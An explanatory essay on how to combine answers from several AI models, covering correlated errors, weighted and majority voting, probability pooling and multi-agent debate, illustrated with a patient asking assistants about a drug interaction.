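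In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured something similar in language models, using two public sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. A Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. For every pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

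When two models on Hugging Face both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%. Almost every pair matched more often than random choice would produce. Two HELM models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A user who asked both would probably have treated their answers as independent.

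Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even unrelated test-takers would tend to choose them, so these figures don't show that the models copied each other or learned the same falsehoods. The explanation makes little difference to a user, who sees two systems agree on a wrong answer either way.

The number of possible answers matters more to her. Two systems that both get a yes-or-no question wrong always agree, but on a question with many options they can give different wrong answers. The table shows how strong the evidence from two systems agreeing is if each is right 70% of the time, independently of the other.

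| Type of question | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 100% | 84% |
| Four options, wrong answers spread evenly | 33% | 94% |
| Four options, wrong answers matching as on HELM | 60% | 90% |

The patient would therefore learn more by asking each assistant "How many hours apart should I take these, if at all?" than by asking "Can I take them together?" Two assistants are less likely to give the same wrong number by chance than the same wrong yes or no, although both could have taken the number from the same page.

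When two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to pick the same wrong option if they are more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the HELM data, this happens about 74% of the time for a pair that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for an average pair. One likely reason is that better models get the ordinary questions right, so a larger share of the questions they still miss have a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Coming from the same company raises the rate of shared errors by only 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face.

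Shared errors also cause trouble when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers to grade the rest. Each grading model gave models weaker than itself higher scores than they deserved, because mistakes they shared were marked correct. Many of the grading models inflated scores especially for models from their own company. A patient who asks one assistant whether another's answer is right runs the same risk.

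In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched various jobs, then simulated employers who each interview the best quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used one of the models, picked at random, about 20% got no interview. Many of those applicants may have been a poor fit, so the gap isn't all due to error. But 20 rejections would not mean that 20 employers had independently found an applicant unsuitable.

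### A vote of fifteen models

Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only questions that both models got wrong. It leaves out how often models get the same questions wrong, which decides the outcome of a yes-or-no vote. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. They gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, with no web access.

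A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The average model scored about 74.6%, so voting was much better, on average, than picking a model at random. But four models did better than the vote, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore true only for a user who already knows which model is best.

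They blame correlated errors for the shortfall, and a rough calculation supports them. If 15 models of this accuracy made independent errors, the majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions, so the weaker models in the panel can't fully explain the result. All 15 would have been right together on only about three questions, but they were all right on 95, because some questions were easy for every model and others hard for most. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure seems to be an average over questions, so it can't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' 60%, which is an average over pairs of models.

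Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group as a whole "knows" the answer. That doesn't follow, because if 15 models each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Nor does having the right answer somewhere in the panel help a user who can't recognise it.

All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on only five, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time. On the remaining questions, the majority was right about 78% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 87%. A lawyer with access to all 15 models would have done well to accept unanimous answers and to follow the best model, not the majority, when they disagreed. She would have needed to know which model was best, but the ranking was fairly stable across areas of law, so results in one area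 would have been a reasonable guide to another.

Agreement is less reassuring on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025) with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions, and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%). Ding estimated that coincidence would produce 38%, allowing for models' preference for some option letters. The result was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5 (67% observed, 31% expected). For Claude Opus 4.7 the figures were 50% and 27%, but with only 12 questions the difference could be chance.

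All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. Ding warns that a minority of GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct, which would make the models look less accurate than they are. The sample is also very small, and Ding presents this analysis as exploratory. But its estimate of how often models would agree by chance is better than that of Kim and colleagues, who assume that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options. Its result is in the same direction as theirs.

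### When one model agrees with itself

A user with only one assistant can ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. Researchers use the term self-consistency for the share of answers that match the most common one, and some products use that share as a measure of confidence.

Ding tested how informative self-consistency is, using 265,000 answers that 53 students collected for a graduate computer science course. Each student gave questions to two versions of GPT-4.1, or to one version with two kinds of prompt, and recorded 50 answers to every question. The questions came from GPQA and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

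In 77% of GPQA cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched. Its most common answer was right in 52% of those cases and 48% of all cases, so high consistency was almost no evidence that an answer was right. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, but its consistency was a better sign of accuracy. Its most common answer was right in 64% of high-consistency cases and 52% of all cases. When it was prompted to reason step by step, these figures rose to 72% and 58%.

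The Claude models showed the same pattern on a smaller test with ten answers per question. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of the three, but its highly consistent answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6. Ding suggests, without testing it, that the later stages of training may make a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. Newer models, and models whose main strength is long internal reasoning, could behave differently.

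Part of the consistency came from the layout of the questions. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in every order for only 56% of the questions. Both versions of the model also avoided option D, whatever it contained. Repeating a question in the same form will not reveal an effect like this, so it is better to change the order of the options or the wording each time.

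In all six of Ding's comparisons, self-consistency predicted correctness better on the mathematics questions than on GPQA. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 in mathematics and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This fits the point about the number of possible answers, since a model that is only guessing will rarely repeat an answer when there are a thousand to choose from.

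Even when consistency can't show that an answer is correct, it can save money. Ding simulated a rule that stops asking a model once its answers clearly agree. The rule used 60% fewer answers than always asking 50 times, and the final answers were wrong equally often because the extra answers would not have changed the result.

### Choosing a panel whose errors differ

Choosing systems from different companies makes their answers a little more independent, judging by Kim and colleagues' figures. So does avoiding models that share an architecture, since sharing one raised the rate of matching wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on Hugging Face. Manrique and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini's than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and concluded that models resemble each other by ability more than by maker. But their measure of resemblance includes right answers,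 so two very accurate models would look alike even if their errors had nothing in common.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a measure of difference that doesn't need an answer key. They collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared the texts with a file-compression program. Such programs save space by storing repeated patterns once, so two texts with many patterns in common take up less room together than apart. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

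[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

The distance between two texts is close to 0 if they are identical and close to 1 if they have nothing in common. Some of the distance only reflects how often each character occurs, so Tieman and Markou scrambled every text, measured again, and removed the part of the distance they could predict from the scrambled texts. The remaining distance depends on how a model orders its text.

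They then gave the same models ten sets of test questions and measured how often each pair made the same mistake, beyond what the difficulty of the questions and the models' error rates would explain. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. When pairs were grouped by similarity in meaning, the more common way to compare texts, shared error was almost the same in both groups (0.141 and 0.139).

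The relation was weak, with a correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and meaning, but it had the same sign on all ten tests. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou studied pairs of models, not panels, so it is unknown how much more accurate a panel chosen this way would be. A model that is very different from the others can also be very inaccurate, and its independence won't make up for answers barely better than guesses.

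An institution with a set of questions whose answers it knows can measure shared error directly. Suppose a hospital pharmacy puts 100 yes-or-no questions to two systems and each gets 30 wrong. With independent errors, both would be wrong on about nine. In general, if each system is wrong in a share e of cases and both are wrong in a share j,

chance that an agreed answer is right = (1 − 2e + j) / (1 − 2e + 2j).

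With e = 0.3, this gives an 84% chance that a shared answer is right if both systems are wrong on the same nine of the 100 questions, and 75% if they are both wrong on the same 20. If both are wrong on the same 30, they always agree, and the second system adds nothing to the first system's 70% accuracy. The test questions have to resemble the ones staff ask, because two systems could share few errors about common drugs and many about rare ones. A hundred questions give only a rough estimate of j.

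The patient has no answer key, but she can compare how her assistants reached their answers. If two of them cite separate studies, their agreement is stronger evidence than if both cite the same web page. Giving every system the same documents, as advised earlier, shows whether a conflict came from missing information, but if the assistants then agree, they may all be repeating an error in the documents. She could first let each assistant search for itself and then give all three the same leaflet. An answer from a source other than a language model, such as a drug-interaction database that pharmacists maintain, is likely to be more independent than a fourth assistant's, provided the first three didn't consult that source.

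## How should answers be combined when some systems are better than others?

A majority vote counts every system equally, which wastes information if some systems are right more often than others. A weighted vote gives each system a number, its weight, and picks the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight. If each system's accuracy is known and the systems make independent errors, probability theory gives the exact best weights, but the accuracies are hard to find out.

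### The best weight

Suppose the patient starts with a 50% belief that her two medicines are safe together, and each assistant is right with its own probability p, whichever answer is true. As before, each yes multiplies her odds by p / (1 − p) and each no divides them by it. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log-odds of yes are

Σ log[p / (1 − p)] over the systems that say yes, minus the same sum over the systems that say no.

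Yes is the more probable answer when this total is above zero. The best weight for a system is therefore log[p / (1 − p)]. No other rule can be right more often, because this one always picks the answer with the higher posterior probability. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

| Accuracy on yes-or-no questions | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
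|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (natural logarithm) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

A system that is right half the time gets no weight, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, because its yes is evidence for no. If the patient starts with a belief other than 50%, the log-odds of that belief are added to the sum.

Suppose a 90% system says no and two 70% systems say yes. The 90% system outweighs them by 2.20 to 1.69. The odds that it is right are 9 / (2.33 × 2.33) = 1.65, a probability of 62%. Three 70% systems would outweigh it by 2.54 to 2.20, and its answer would have only a 41% chance of being right. If those three run on one model and always agree, they count as one vote, and the 90% system's answer is 79% likely to be right.

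Giving every system an equal vote can make a panel less accurate than its best member. A majority vote of the 90% system and two independent 70% systems is right 86.8% of the time. The best weighted vote is right 90% of the time, because the two weaker systems have less combined weight than the strong one. Adding a third 70% system raises the weighted vote's accuracy to only 91%.

When a question has more than two options, weaker systems should get more weight relative to stronger ones. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best weight for a system with accuracy p is log[(K − 1)p / (1 − p)], where K is the number of options, provided that wrong answers are spread evenly. On a four-option question, the 90% system gets a weight of 3.30 and each 70% system gets 1.95. Two 70% systems that agree now outweigh the 90% system if it disagrees with them. Their answer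 has a 63% chance of being right, compared with 35% for the 90% system's answer, because two independent systems seldom pick the same wrong option.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well language models judge which of two responses is better. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench test set, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92%, and their majority vote was right on 93.3%. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models with equal votes lowered the panel's accuracy to 91.5%. The small models averaged only 66%, and a system with that accuracy would get about a quarter of the weight of a 92% system. On 300 pairs from a second test set, the small models averaged 65% and the top three 71%, and the larger panel was more accurate than the panel of three, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Differences of two or three points on so few pairs could be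 chance.

### Measuring accuracy with known answers

A hospital pharmacy that tests its systems for shared errors can measure their accuracy with the same questions. The number of questions it needs depends mainly on the gap it wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each system needs about

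n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions. Telling 70% from 80% takes roughly 290 questions per system, and telling 75% from 80% takes about 1,090.

The formula assumes that each system answers different questions. If both answer the same ones, only the questions that exactly one system gets right help show which is more accurate. If both are wrong on 15 of every 100 questions, about 155 questions are enough to distinguish 70% accuracy from 80%. Shared errors reduce the number of questions needed for this comparison, even though they make voting less reliable.

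Short tests give unreliable weights. On 20 questions, a system that is right 70% of the time will usually score somewhere between 10 and 18. A system that happens to score 20 gets an infinite weight from the formula and can outweigh any number of others. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record, which reduces that weight to log(21 / 1), or about 3.0. Berend and Kontorovich analyse another option for short records, using the measured accuracy minus one half as the weight. This weight can never exceed 0.5, but it gives outstanding systems too little influence, so a 90% system would only tie with two 70% systems.

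Moderate errors in the weights often do little harm. If two systems that are each 70% accurate disagree with a single system that is 84.5% accurate, the two answers are equally likely to be right. A pharmacy that confuses 83% accuracy with 86% for the single system will sometimes choose the less likely answer, but only when the two answers are almost equally likely to be right.

Weighting systems by their past accuracy can mislead if they were tested on questions whose answers they had already seen. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) asked 15 models, without web access, to estimate the probabilities of events listed on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on the main set of 208 questions, many of which had been settled before its training data ended. On 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended, it ranked ninth, while Llama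 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from fourteenth to sixth. Chance probably explains part of the change, but weights based on the first ranking would have been badly wrong for the second set of questions.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that an institution with few labelled questions usually does better to keep all its systems and use the labels to correct each one's scores than to drop the weakest. The weight formula supports this, since it still gives a small vote to a system that is right 60% of the time, provided its errors are independent of the others'.

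### Estimating accuracy from the votes alone

Often nobody has an answer key. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each voter's error rates from the votes themselves. It runs in a loop:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a provisional answer key.
2. Score each system against the key. The full method fills in an error table for each system, with how often it gives each answer when each answer is correct.
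3. Put these scores into Bayes' rule to get a new probability for each possible answer to each question.
4. Use those probabilities as the new key, so that an answer with a 59% probability counts as 59% right, and repeat from step 2 until the figures stop changing.

In a simplified example of the loop, each system has a single accuracy, and systems A, B and C answer 100 yes-or-no questions. All three agree on 60, while A disagrees with the other two on 5, B on 10 and C on 25. Scored against the majority, A gets 95%, B 90% and C 75%. On the five questions where A is alone, those scores give the majority only a 59% chance of being right, because B and C together barely outweigh A. The method therefore raises its estimate of A's accuracy and lowers the other two, and on the third pass the majority's chance drops below 50%. The estimates settle at 98%, 86% and 71%, and A's lone answers end up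 with a 79% chance of being right. The method rates A as the best system because B and C each agree with A more often than with each other.

Correlated errors can make this method rank the best system last. Suppose that A and B run on the same underlying model, that C was right on all 25 questions where they outvoted it, and that the majority was right on the rest. C's true accuracy is then 100%, A's is 70% and B's is 65%. The votes are the same as before, so the method still puts C last. It assumes that systems agree only because they are right or by coincidence, and it cannot detect a shared mistake.

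*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the method with other rules, using nine language models from seven families and four tests of 1,000 items each. In three of the tests, the models judged the logical relation between short texts, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The fourth test was RewardBench.

| Share right | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
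|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by measured accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

Dawid–Skene did slightly better than a plain vote on AlphaNLI but worse on MNLI, which Kohli attributes to correlated errors. The experiment can't establish Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can make up for such errors. Kohli used raw accuracies as weights, which give a 90% system only 1.3 times the weight of a 70% one, while the log-odds formula gives it 2.6 times the weight. On MNLI, the models' accuracies ran from 64% to 72%, so the five worst would outvote the four best under either formula, and weighting had little chance to help. Following the best model is also a weighting scheme, with all the weight on one system. It clearly beat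 the plain vote on three of the four tests, but finding the best model requires an answer key. Kohli also tried weights that allow for correlations between errors, which helped on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

Small question sets are also a problem for Dawid–Skene, because on a five-point rating scale each system's error table has 25 cells, and 50 questions leave most of them nearly empty. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) measured how well the combined ratings of five models matched the ranking that human raters gave. On 1,600 news summaries, the correlation was 0.555 for Dawid–Skene and 0.521 for a plain average. On random sets of 50 summaries, it was 0.529 and 0.526. Ahn's method, which needs only five numbers per model on such a scale, reached 0.550 on the small sets. Its advantage over the average was greatest when some models agreed with the rest of the panel much more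 than others did. A user can check for this before collecting any labels, although models that share errors would also agree unusually often.

Ai and colleagues obtained more consistent gains. They estimated each model's accuracy from how often pairs of models agreed, then used the log-odds weights. Across 16 panels of four models and three datasets, this beat a majority vote in 47 of 48 cases. For the panel of the strongest models, accuracy rose modestly, from 72.2% to 73.7% on judging which of two responses people prefer and from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The best single model scored higher on MMLU, at 91.0%. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties, because four voters often split 2–2 on a two-option question, where a plain vote has no winner and almost any sensible weights would help.

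### Learning weights as outcomes arrive

For some questions, the correct answer becomes known later. A shop that asks three systems each evening whether it will sell out of bread the next day can then see which systems were right. The weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1989, uses this feedback to adjust how much each system's vote counts. Every system starts with a weight of 1, the side with more total weight wins each vote, and each system that was wrong then loses half its weight.

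| Day | Systems that were right | Weights of A, B, C before the vote | Weight behind the right answer | Weight behind the wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | Wrong |
| 2 | A and B | 1, ½, ½ | 1.5 | 0.5 | Right |
| 3 | A | 1, ½, ¼ | 1 | 0.75 | Right |
| 4 | B and C | 1, ¼, ⅛ | 0.375 | 1 | Wrong |
| 5 | A | ½, ¼, ⅛ | 0.5 | 0.375 | Right |

The algorithm makes two mistakes here, and an equal vote would have made three. It also comes with a guarantee. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side and loses half its value, so the total falls to at most three-quarters of what it was. With n systems, the total after M wrong votes is at most n × (3/4)ᴹ. The best system, with m mistakes, still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, and the total can't be smaller than that. It follows that

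M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n).

The guarantee holds for any sequence of questions, however correlated the errors are and even if an opponent chooses the questions, but it is loose. If the best of three systems is wrong on 20 days out of 100, the formula allows the weighted vote to be wrong on up to 52. A variant follows one system each day, chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. With a penalty of 20% instead of 50%, this variant makes at most about 28 mistakes on average in the same example.

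These methods suit an institution that handles many similar cases and learns how they turned out. They don't help the patient, who asks her question once and may never learn which assistant was right.

### Answers given as probabilities

A system can state a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose one assistant puts the chance of a harmful interaction at 1% and another at 40%. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the probabilities, which is 20.5% with equal weights. Logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability, which is 7.6% with the same weights.

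The two rules differ most when one system is nearly certain. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that no single system can veto an outcome under linear pooling. Under logarithmic pooling, one answer of 0% forces the result to 0% unless another system gives 100%. A patient who fears that one assistant has wrongly ruled out a danger is safer with the linear rule.

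The theoretical appeal of logarithmic pooling, which *LLM-Prior* (2025) credits to Genest and colleagues, is that it alone gives the same result whether each system updates on new evidence before pooling or the pooled answer is updated afterwards. But neither average treats agreement as extra evidence. If two systems each move from a 50% prior to 80% on independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%, while both averages stay at 80%. Logarithmic pooling can reach 94% if each weight is 1 instead of ½, but only independent evidence justifies those weights.

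In tests on language models, linear pooling has done better than logarithmic pooling so far. Forecasting studies usually report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On Douven's 94 later questions, the plain average of 15 models scored 0.313, the median scored 0.343, and equal-weight logarithmic pooling did worse still. All three did worse than saying 50% every time. A likely reason is the models' overconfidence, which averaging only partly cancels and logarithmic pooling amplifies.

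Douven also used logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to fit weights on 160 earlier questions. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, and the fitted rule scored 0.241. Douven's explanation is that the fitted rule makes use of differences between the models' errors. This has some support, since the rule rated a random true statement above a random false one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average. But much of the improvement may come from hedging. Douven found that a formula based only on the difference between two models' probabilities scored 0.243, even though it can never give a probability below 27% or above 73%.

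Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested fitted weights on a larger scale, with 70 forecasters in 16 overlapping groups. They asked whether two models, each worse than the best model in their group, could match it when combined. Linear pooling with equal weights did so for 6% of 1,121 pairs. With weights fitted on past questions, linear pooling did so for 28% and logarithmic pooling for 7%. Fitted linear pooling also beat both members of the pair in 96% of pairs. At least one pair matched the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, but Peng and colleagues identified those pairs from the test results, which a user choosing a pair in advance wouldn't have. Combining more than three models brought no consistent benefit.

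A stated probability can also serve as a weight for a single question. A calibrated system that states 80% confidence should get a weight of log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 on that question, whatever its average accuracy. But an uncalibrated system that states 99% and is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 4.60, enough to overrule three calibrated systems that each state 80% and total 4.16. The remedy is to replace each stated probability with the system's past accuracy at that level of confidence. Even then, the weights will hardly differ if the systems nearly always state the same confidence, as the five fact-checking models did when they rated their confidence 9 or 10 on 76% of their answers. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) instead has each system signal its confidence by attaching a wager to its forecast, and uses the wagers as weights.

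### The surprisingly popular answer

All of these rules work poorly when most of the panel shares a misconception. Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed a rule for that situation in 2017. Each panel member gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more common than the panel predicted.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which is actually Harrisburg. Suppose 65% of people say yes, but on average people predict that 80% will. "No" then gets 35% of the votes when people predicted only 20%, so it is surprisingly popular and wins. This happens because people who know the right answer tend to know that the mistake is common, while people who make the mistake expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

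The surprisingly popular rule needs a large group whose members reason from the same background knowledge, and the people who are right must expect to be outnumbered. Ai and colleagues simulated four systems with independent errors that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions. A majority vote scored 85.1%, the surprisingly popular rule 79.9% and a vote with the best weights 91.4%. The rule corrects for a shared bias, and these systems had none, so the correction only took support away from the answer that most systems had rightly chosen. They also calculated the expected votes from past patterns of agreement instead of asking the systems to predict each other. The result is a good reason not to use the rule on a small panel with independent errors, but it doesn't show whether language models can predict each other's mistakes well enough for the rule to work on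 a misconception that most of them share.

### When votes on linked questions contradict each other

Better weights can't fix a problem that arises when a panel votes on several connected questions. Suppose the patient should avoid the combination if the first medicine raises the level of the second in her blood and a higher level would harm her. Her three assistants answer as follows:

| | Does the level rise? | Would a higher level harm her? | Should she avoid the combination? |
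|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant B | Yes | No | No |
| Assistant C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each assistant is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for avoiding the combination and rejects the conclusion. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always avoid it if the rule treats all voters and all questions alike and settles each question only by the votes on that question. Unequal weights guarantee consistency only when one system outweighs all the others together, and the panel then repeats that system's answers.

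There are two standard remedies. A premise-based procedure takes a vote on each of the two reasons and derives the conclusion from the results, so the patient avoids the combination. A conclusion-based procedure takes a vote only on the conclusion, so she takes both medicines without any agreed explanation of why that is safe.

The choice of procedure affects accuracy as well as consistency. Suppose each assistant judges each reason correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. If the danger is real, the premise-based procedure warns the patient 61% of the time and the conclusion-based one 49%. If only one of the two reasons holds, the combination is safe, and the premise-based procedure gives a false warning 17% of the time, compared with 11% for the conclusion-based one. The premise-based procedure is better when a missed danger is much worse than an unnecessary warning, as it usually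 is with medicines.

Rankings can produce a similar contradiction. If three assistants rank treatments X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings always meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, infers that groups of language models have no optimal way to reach a decision. This holds for conflicts over priorities, such as how much pain relief is worth a given risk, but it is too pessimistic about questions with a true answer. For those, a rule only has to be right as often as possible, and the log-odds vote is optimal if the systems' errors are independent and their accuracies are known.

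## Does it help to let the systems discuss the question with each other?

A discussion lets the systems revise their answers before anyone counts them, whereas voting and weighting take each answer as final. The patient could try this by pasting each assistant's answer about her medicines into the other two chats and asking whether it changes their answers. An assistant that overlooked something might then notice it. But if only one assistant has the right answer, it might abandon it after seeing the other two answers.

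### How a discussion works

Most experiments use some version of a procedure that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Papers usually call it multi-agent debate, although nobody tells the systems which side to argue, as in a debate before a judge. It has four steps:

1. Each system answers the question without seeing the other answers.
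2. Each system receives the others' answers and reasoning, with a request to treat them as advice and give an updated answer.
3. The systems repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree.
4. The most common final answer wins.

According to Tillmann, some designs replace the final vote with a model that picks the answer, or continue the discussion until no system objects. Nearly all of them also limit the number of rounds.

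Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of discussion. In one of their examples, two copies worked out how many gems were in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy arrived at 225 by trial and error. The other calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. After reading that solution, the first copy corrected the rubies but got the emeralds wrong and answered 560. It reached 595 after another exchange.

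| Share right | One answer | Vote of three | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | not reported | 71.1% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | not reported | 73.8% |

Du and colleagues also found cases in which every copy was wrong at first and the discussion still ended with the right answer, which a vote on the first answers could never do. But in school mathematics, the discussion's lead over a vote was within the margin of error. The discussion also used at least twice as many model answers as the vote, so its lead may have come from the extra answers and not from the copies reading each other's work.

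### Why discussion might change nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) makes the main theoretical case against discussion. It models each system's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, a system draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds a ball of the matching colour for each one.

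Suppose the patient's three assistants are copies of one model. Each starts with an urn of ten balls, seven for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so each is right 70% of the time. After one exchange, every urn holds 13 balls.

| Right first answers | How often | Right balls afterwards | Chance that each next answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 34.3% | 10 of 13 | 76.9% |
| Two | 44.1% | 9 of 13 | 69.2% |
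| One | 18.9% | 8 of 13 | 61.5% |
| None | 2.7% | 7 of 13 | 53.8% |

The average of the last column, weighted by how often each case occurs, is exactly 70%. A particular discussion can help or hurt, but each assistant's expected accuracy stays the same after any number of rounds. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

A vote after the exchange is slightly less accurate than a vote before it (78.0% compared with 78.4% in this example), because assistants that have read the same answers tend to be right or wrong together. If they started with a tenth as many balls, they would be much easier to sway, and the later vote would be right only 74.5% of the time.

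The theorem assumes that the systems are identical and all read one another (or meet some equivalent condition), and that each treats the others' answers purely as votes. In the model, a wrong answer therefore sways the other systems as much as a right one does, whatever reasons come with it. Experiments are needed to show whether language models discuss questions this way.

### Discussion compared with a plain vote

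Choi and colleagues gave seven sets of test questions to five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and to five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, both small open models. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after several rounds of discussion.

| Average over seven tests | One answer | Vote of five | After two rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

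The averages combine tests with very different results. On the arithmetic questions, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time and its two-round discussion 76%. On the five non-mathematics tests, Qwen did slightly better with discussion (70.3%) than with a vote (69.1%), but Llama still did better with a vote (66.1%) than with discussion (64.7%). With three copies of GPT-4, one round of discussion and a plain vote scored within about a point of each other on all four tests.

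Choi and colleagues also found a possible reason why Du and colleagues' results had looked better. The earlier program for finding the final answer in each response sometimes missed correct ones. With that program, discussion scored 75.3% on school mathematics and voting scored 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told the models to put the final answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%.

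Their evidence for the martingale itself is weaker. The average accuracy of individual copies was mostly flat from round 1 to round 5, although Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. But Choi and colleagues call the independent answers round 0. If their accuracy figures follow the same numbering, they leave out the first exchange, in which Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 81% to 54%. A martingale would not produce such a drop. The limit of 512 tokens (a few hundred words) per response may have caused it by cutting off longer revisions before the final answer.

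### When discussion can add something

Discussion can help more when the systems have different information. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that if all systems have the same evidence, their messages can't contain any information about the answer beyond that evidence. Discussion may still let them process the evidence for longer, but so would other uses of the same computing time.

Discussion can help when each system has different evidence. Suppose three assistants each see a different playing card and must say whether the number of red cards among the three is odd. One card, or even two, gives no clue, so a vote among them is worthless. But they can settle the question by telling each other what they hold.

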